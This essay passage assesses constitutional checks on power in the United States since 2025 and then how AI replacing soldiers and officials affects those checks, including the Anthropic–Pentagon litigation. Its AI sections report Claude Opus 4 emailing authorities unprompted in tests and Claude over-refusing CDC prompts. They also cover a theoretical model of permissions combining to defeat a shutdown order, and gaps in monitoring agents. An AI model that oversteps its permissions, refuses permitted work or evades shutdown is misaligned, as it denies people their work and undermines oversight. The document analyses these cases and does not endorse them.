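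Countries with a constitutional right to unionize can respect unions more often than other countries even if the text has no effect. In an invented sample of 100 countries, 50 have strong unions and 50 have weak ones. The constitution protects union rights in 40 of the countries with strong unions but only ten of those with weak unions. Whatever the constitution says, governments respect unions in 90% of the countries where unions are strong and 30% of those where they are weak. As a result, 78% of the countries with the constitutional right respect unions, compared with 42% of those without it, a gap of 36 points.

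Chilton and Versteeg tried to reduce this bias by estimating each country's general inclination to adopt constitutional rights and comparing countries with similar inclinations. That helps, but such countries can still have unions of very different strength. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (Chilton and Versteeg 2020) added survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five other countries. Randomly choosing who is told that a policy is unconstitutional can show whether that information causes disapproval, but disapproving in a survey is much easier than joining a protest. *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review of the book, describes the difficulties of counting violations and isolating causes but still finds the book's results credible.

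There is good evidence that leaders prefer to stay within the letter of a clear rule. There is weaker evidence that the rule changes who ends up with power, because the people willing to defend a constitution would often have resisted without one.

### Congress and the presidency since 2025

The United States is an unusually hard test for these theories. It has the oldest national constitution still in force, strong courts and thousands of independent organizations, and since January 2025 its president, Donald Trump, has claimed very broad powers.

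V-Dem's experts reported a collapse in Congress's role. Nord and colleagues found that the US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in a single year, to 0.57, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Hungary under Orbán took about four years to fall as far. The component for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century. Nord and colleagues call this a loss of one-third, though their figures give 29%. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

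The fall in the legislative score comes from ratings of whether Congress would investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. One of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Nord and colleagues also note that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The number of laws is weak evidence, because one of the 49 was a huge tax and spending act. Congress also failed to object when the administration cancelled spending that Congress had approved, which is stronger evidence.

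Madison's theory doesn't explain this well unless it accounts for parties. Republicans controlled both houses and had every legal means to resist the president, but many lacked the motive because they agreed with him or feared the voters who did. It is hard to tell from an expert rating whether a legislature has given up or approves of what the president is doing, but it restrains him less in either case.

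V-Dem's score for election quality did not change in 2025 because experts rate elections only in election years. The 2025 score still described the 2024 vote.

### Did the government obey the courts?

Opponents turned to the courts instead of Congress. Nord and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 lawsuits against the administration. The table shows some of the most important rulings from the first thirteen months.

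| Date and court | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, district court | Turn back planes deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law | The planes flew on to El Salvador |
| April 2025, Supreme Court | Facilitate the release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, deported to El Salvador by mistake | The government brought him back eight weeks later and charged him with a crime |
| May 2025, Supreme Court | The president may keep two dismissed members of independent boards out of office while they sue | The president prevailed for the time being |
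| June 2025, Supreme Court | Judges generally may not block a policy for people who have not sued | Opponents turned to class actions |
| September 2025, Supreme Court | The government may withhold $4 billion in foreign aid during a lawsuit | The money went unspent |
| December 2025, Supreme Court | The president may not deploy the National Guard in Illinois for now | Trump announced a withdrawal eight days later |
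| February 2026, Supreme Court | A 1977 emergency law does not authorize tariffs | Trump imposed a new 10% tariff under another law |

The administration denied defying the order about the planes, arguing that they had already left American airspace. The Supreme Court later set the order aside because the case belonged in another district, but it required the government to give detainees a chance to challenge their deportation. Appeals stalled the original judge's attempt to punish officials for contempt.

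The government thus complied more reliably with the Supreme Court than with lower courts, though sometimes slowly. Nord and colleagues treat the new tariff as a way around the February ruling, but it formally complied because it relied on a different law passed by Congress. That law limits such tariffs to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. V-Dem's ratings of compliance fell substantially for both the Supreme Court and the judiciary as a whole.

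A president's obedience to the courts is also hard to interpret because judges can avoid giving orders they expect a president to defy. In the Abrego Garcia case, the Supreme Court told the government to "facilitate" his release and asked the lower court to respect the president's authority over foreign affairs. A stronger order might have brought him home sooner, or the government might have defied it and shown that nobody could enforce it.

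Even when a court clearly rules that a leader broke the law, it may not undo what he did. Early in 2025, Trump dismissed the inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse, at about 17 agencies. In September, a federal judge found that he had broken a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them.

The attacks on law firms closely resemble Weingast's model. Trump issued orders punishing firms that had represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and four judges ruled in their favour. Nine others made deals with the administration, promising almost $1 billion of free legal work in total. Firms would have been much harder to punish if they had united, but a firm that fought alone could expect to lose clients to its rivals. The firms that settled had constitutional rights too, but they judged that defending them would be too expensive.

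### Lawful control or a power grab?

The Trump administration and its defenders say the president is using his office as the Constitution provides. Article II gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president, and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. On this view, known as the unitary executive theory, an agency head whom the president cannot dismiss exercises presidential power without answering to him or to any voter. The legal scholars Steven Calabresi and Christopher Yoo argued in a 2008 book that presidents since George Washington have claimed this control over the executive branch. Trump's supporters add that he won an election after promising to bring the bureaucracy under control, and that individual unelected district judges had been blocking national policies.

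Nord and colleagues understate the theory's standing by calling it a fringe doctrine. The Supreme Court accepted much of it in 2020, when it ruled five to four that Congress could not protect the sole head of a consumer agency from dismissal. The Court also sided with the administration on most of the emergency requests it decided in 2025.

Critics reply that Congress creates the agencies and may decide how independent they should be. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Officials who can refuse a president's improper request help check the president's power, as Madison wanted rival branches to do. The political scientist Steven Levitsky, whom Nord and colleagues cite, goes much further than most critics and thinks the United States is already under a form of authoritarian rule.

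The defence is much stronger for some of Trump's actions than for others. The unitary executive theory is about who controls the executive branch, so it can justify dismissing an agency head but not taking over powers that belong to Congress, such as taxing and spending, or punishing law firms for their choice of clients. Calabresi himself joined a legal brief against the tariffs. Someone can therefore accept the theory and still think Trump has violated the Constitution.

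Lawful acts can weaken the limits on a leader, as they did in Hungary. A president who can legally dismiss every official who investigates him has fewer people to fear. The Supreme Court may therefore be right that the dismissals are legal, while V-Dem's experts, who rate how far anyone restrains the president, may also be right to lower their ratings.

The dispute also makes it harder for citizens to act together, which in Weingast's model requires both groups to see the same act as a violation. Many Americans see the dismissals as a president managing his staff, and many others see them as the start of a dictatorship. Large protests still followed, and Nord and colleagues report that seven million people attended some 2,700 rallies on 18 October 2025. A crowd drawn mainly from one side of politics warns a president about the next election, but it threatens him much less than a revolt by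 his own supporters would.

### The elections of November 2026

The V-Dem Institute (2026) had called the midterm elections a critical test for American democracy. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

The result is good evidence that the opposition could still compete and win. The Constitution helped by leaving the running of elections mainly to the states, so a president cannot replace the officials who count the votes as he can replace an agency head. As with Orbán's defeat, however, the margin was wide, so the result is little evidence of what would have happened after a close election.

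The new majorities will have the means and the motive that Madison wanted. They can demand documents, hold hearings and refuse to fund programmes, and the Senate can reject the president's nominees. They will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to pass a law, and two-thirds of the Senate to remove him. If V-Dem's ratings of congressional oversight recover in 2027, much of the fall in 2025 will have reflected which party held Congress. That would be reassuring about Congress as an institution, but it would also mean that Congress barely restrains a president whose party controls it.

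The Constitution's clearest limit on Trump, the Twenty-second Amendment, has yet to be tested. It bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and his second term ends on 20 January 2029. Leaders in other countries most often got around term limits by amending their constitutions, but in the United States an amendment would need the approval of 38 of the 50 states.

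## What checks remain when AI does the work of soldiers and officials?

A constitutional limit restrains a president only if somebody acts on it, and that person has often been a soldier or an official. They can obstruct an order by refusing it, as Brazil's army commander did in 2022, or by carrying it out slowly, as many South Korean soldiers did in 2024. They can also leak what they know, as a Hungarian police captain did before the 2026 election, or resign. An AI system that does their work will do these things reliably only if somebody designs it to.

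### How often people refuse

People obey terrible orders more often than the famous refusals suggest. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his nearly 500 men to shoot most of the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse the older men if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that only 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it or stopped. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers kept giving supposedly dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to, though critics have since found that some suspected the shocks were fake.

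Nobody has a reliable figure for how often people refuse orders to help seize power. Historians write about refusals that changed an outcome, while obedience often looks routine, as it did when Tunisian soldiers kept parliament's gates shut. Counting famous cases therefore exaggerates how often people refuse.

A refusal also fails if someone else will do the job. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and his deputy refused too, but the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening. The refusals still caused such a public outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within ten months.

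Suppose an illegal plan needs ten officials, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 89%. If the leader can try up to three people for each post, the chance that at least one post stays unfilled is 8%. Refusals therefore matter most when a leader is short of time or replacements, as Bolsonaro was.

Copies of one AI model would not decide independently. Among 1,000 soldiers who each have a 5% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 50 will refuse, and the others will notice. If 1,000 robots run the same software, which has a 5% chance of treating the order as illegal, there is a 95% chance that all of them fire. But if developers could make refusal almost certain, a leader could not replace the robots with more willing copies. Because people so rarely refuse, well-designed AI could be a better check than soldiers, provided that the leader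 cannot change the design.

### AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers train AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for order otherwise. It calls an agent that is loyal to its user but ignores the law an "AI henchman". Fear of trial influenced some officers in Seoul, but a court cannot jail software. The paper therefore proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and keeping agents that don't follow the law out of the most sensitive government work.

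Davidson and colleagues also want AI developers to include a rule that their models must obey the law. Such a rule could fail without anyone openly rejecting it, they write, if an army trained its robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specified which takes priority.

Some developers already have rules about illegitimate power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold the person to account. OpenAI covers the subject less directly in its equivalent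 document, the Model Spec, whose September 2025 version rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

Under these rules, AI would not leak information or obey slowly, two methods that people have used against their leaders. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly, like a conscientious objector. It tells Claude not to secretly withhold effort and, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to act as enforcers of the law. This caution is reasonable, because a model that misread the evidence could report innocent people. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or journalists about apparent fraud, after testers had given it the means and told it to act boldly. But if an AI refuses an order in private, nobody else will know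 unless its records reach someone outside the leader's control.

There is little public evidence on how well models follow these rules when it matters. Refusing a plainly worded request to plan a coup is an easy test, but a real order might be to guard a parliament during an emergency, which could mean protecting it or blockading it. Models can also refuse too much. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but an army might respond to similar refusals by demanding a model without the safeguard.

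A developer can remove a rule by retraining the model, and a powerful customer can ask the developer to do so. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and said that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies, also has weaker monitoring than the commercial version. The monitoring software gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

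### Dividing control of military AI

As Davidson and colleagues recommend, governments could also make sure no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, they could require several officials to approve any use of armed robots inside the country.

Suppose each of five such officials independently has a 30% chance of backing an illegal order. If any three can approve it, the order goes through 16% of the time. If all five must approve, it goes through 0.2% of the time. But suppose each official also has a 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency. Requiring all five would block a lawful defence 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% when any three are enough.

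The calculation fails if one president appoints all five, because they may then think alike. It would help if the legislature chose some of them and set the arrangement in law, so that the president could not change it alone. The closest precedent, the control of nuclear weapons, is not encouraging, because the American president alone can order the use of these weapons, even though launch crews work in pairs to prevent an unauthorized launch.

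Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter at one company could corrupt only part of the force. The purchasing department could undo this protection by giving one supplier most of the work, and it may be tempted to because a single system is cheaper to run. No army has yet tested the idea against a real plot.

Approving each AI system separately is not enough if the systems work together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a theoretical model, worked out by hand, in which individually harmless permissions could combine to defeat a lawful order to shut a system down.

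### Audits and outside evaluators

Companies could also audit their models for secret loyalties. Access to training data was decisive in the auditing experiment described earlier, and Davidson and colleagues recommend examining the data and the training code as well as the model. They also want security at AI companies strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering with a model. A weakness of these audits is that those executives usually decide what auditors may see.

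Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. OpenAI can also redact confidential information, and it can ask the groups to delay publication.

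There is some evidence that outside evaluation works. In October, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, including training runs that had no monitoring when the review began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. But the review was about agents escaping the company's control, and it would be harder to catch an executive who wanted an AI to obey him. A company that invited evaluators in can send them away unless a law requires their presence.

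### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused a US government demand over the military use of its AI models. The Department of Defense had given the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them through its software or see how the department used Claude.

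In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

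The department objected to a company deciding how the military could use its own tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which he took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

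Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that operation. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later swore that the company had never wanted a role in approving operations. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, she said the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" the department's lawful decisions.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. It was hard to reconcile calling the company a danger with treating it as indispensable.

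Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

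### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts reached different conclusions.

| Question | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did it apply? | A law aimed at adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems | A broader 2018 law on risks in government purchasing |
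| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes, and nothing suggested sabotage | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, a later hearing was enough |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government had first warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin wrote that Hegseth's department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its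 criticism.

The D.C. Circuit focused on future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". He accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

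The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling rejects the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. The department has been replacing Claude, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that it had nearly finished doing so for classified work.

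Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

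### Is a company's refusal a check or a private veto?

Anthropic's refusal made the department's demand public and forced the government to defend its response in court, but it did not stop the department from getting AI without the two limits. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within months, whereas Bolsonaro had no time to replace his army commander. Buying from several suppliers protects a country against a plot inside one of them, but it also makes it easier for a government to drop a supplier that objects.

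The penalty for refusing may matter more than the refusal itself. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier may be willing to lose one contract on principle, but probably not if refusing could also drive away its other customers.

The government's supporters see the company as the unaccountable power. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a pro-Trump policy institute, accepts that a company may criticize the department and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Amodei is unelected, and another executive might use the same freedom to deny AI to a legislature he disliked.

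This objection is weaker against what Anthropic did than against what a company in its position might do later. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, had no technical means to enforce them, and offered to help its customer leave, which is closer to resigning than to mutiny. If only one company had AI good enough to defend the country, the same refusal would be a real veto over defence policy, and voters could not remove whoever used that veto.

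Katsas's concern about training is more serious, because a supplier has more influence over a model's behaviour than over how a customer uses it. The fear that a supplier might build a model to fail the officials who use it is similar to Davidson and colleagues' concern about secret loyalties. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and banning a company that discloses its limits does not help to find companies that hide theirs. Testing is a better answer than a ban, and the department and outside cloud companies already test each new version of Claude before use. Anthropic cannot change a model once the department is running it.

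Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding which uses are lawful. If it banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, whichever company supplied the model. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

### Who decides whether an order is lawful?

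The Anthropic case took judges more than six months, and they still disagreed, while a robot outside a parliament might have only seconds to decide whether an order was legal. If it relied on its own reading of the law, the engineers who trained it would have enormous influence over the outcome. If it relied on lawyers the president had appointed, it would not protect anyone from him. Waiting for a court would avoid both problems but could be disastrous during an invasion.

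It would help to set the rule according to what a mistake would cost. Let *p* now stand for the probability that an order is illegal, *C* for the harm of obeying an illegal order, and *D* for the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less harm on average if

*p* > *D* / (*C* + *D*).

Suppose a robot soldier is ordered to clear a parliament by force. Wrongly obeying might end a democracy, a harm we could score as 1,000. Wrongly refusing might cause a harm of only 10, because people could still deal with an intruder. The robot should then refuse if the chance that the order is illegal is above about 1%. In a battle against an invader, wrongly refusing could cause a harm of 500, which raises the threshold to about 33% if the harm of wrongly obeying is still 1,000.

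Machines could have strict rules about using force against legislators, judges, voters and protesters, and looser ones for foreign combat. The rules would have to depend on who the target is and where, since leaders often accuse their opponents of siding with a foreign enemy, as Yoon did. Clear constitutional rules would also help, because software can check whether a majority of lawmakers has voted to end martial law much more reliably than it can judge whether an emergency is real.

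### Should an elected president's machines obey him?

Refusal by soldiers and officials can itself threaten democracy. Voters choose a president to run the executive branch, and their vote has little effect if his staff ignore him. In March 1914, when Parliament was about to pass a law granting Ireland self-government, nearly 60 British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than move against the law's opponents in Ulster. The elected government backed down. AI that refused any order its developers disliked could obstruct an elected government on a far larger scale.

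The president's election is a strong argument for making government AI obey lawful orders, including unpopular ones. It does not justify making AI obey illegal orders, because voters elect a president to act within the law. Many armies already require soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders. A similar rule for AI would not reduce the president's lawful power, though it would remove the practical freedom of having subordinates who don't ask questions. The legislature has a better claim to write the rule than the president or an AI company.

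A leader might still remove the rule later. Davidson and colleagues admit this about many of their safeguards, but they think some would survive because no one person could remove them. They also suggest that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. Even powerful people have reason to support such limits while they don't know who will hold office next.

If a president tries to remove a safeguard while people still run the army, engineers can object, officers can resign and legislators can investigate. Far fewer people will be able to resist if he waits until machines have replaced most of the army's staff. Safeguards meant to replace the check those people provide therefore need to be in place, and hard to repeal, before they leave.

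### Who else should have powerful AI?

Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has sole access. A legislature could use it to search government records for signs of a plot, and a court could use it to examine technical evidence.

Legislatures and courts need access to AI that the executive cannot cut off. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement with Anthropic to supply Claude to the executive, Congress and the courts. On 27 February 2026, hours after Trump's order, the GSA told federal agencies that it was immediately suspending Anthropic's models on its AI platform. A legislature would be safer with its own budget and contracts, and more than one supplier.

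Spreading powerful AI also creates more chances for it to reach criminals or terrorists. If each organization with a copy has a 1% chance per year of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with ten organizations and 63% with a hundred. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own computers and giving others remote access, but this also lets the companies switch it off or watch what users do.

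The danger of sharing advanced AI with legislators and judges depends on what it can do. They need help with law, budgets and evidence, and rarely with designing a virus or breaking into a power grid. Developers could therefore give them a version that is as capable as the government's at most office work, with strong safeguards on the most dangerous skills. Hacking is the hardest capability to share, because an opposition checking whether the army's robots were secretly built to obey a particular person or group needs some of the same skills as someone trying to take control of them. Independent technical staff who answer to the legislature could do these checks under strict security, so that each party would not need its own hacking model.
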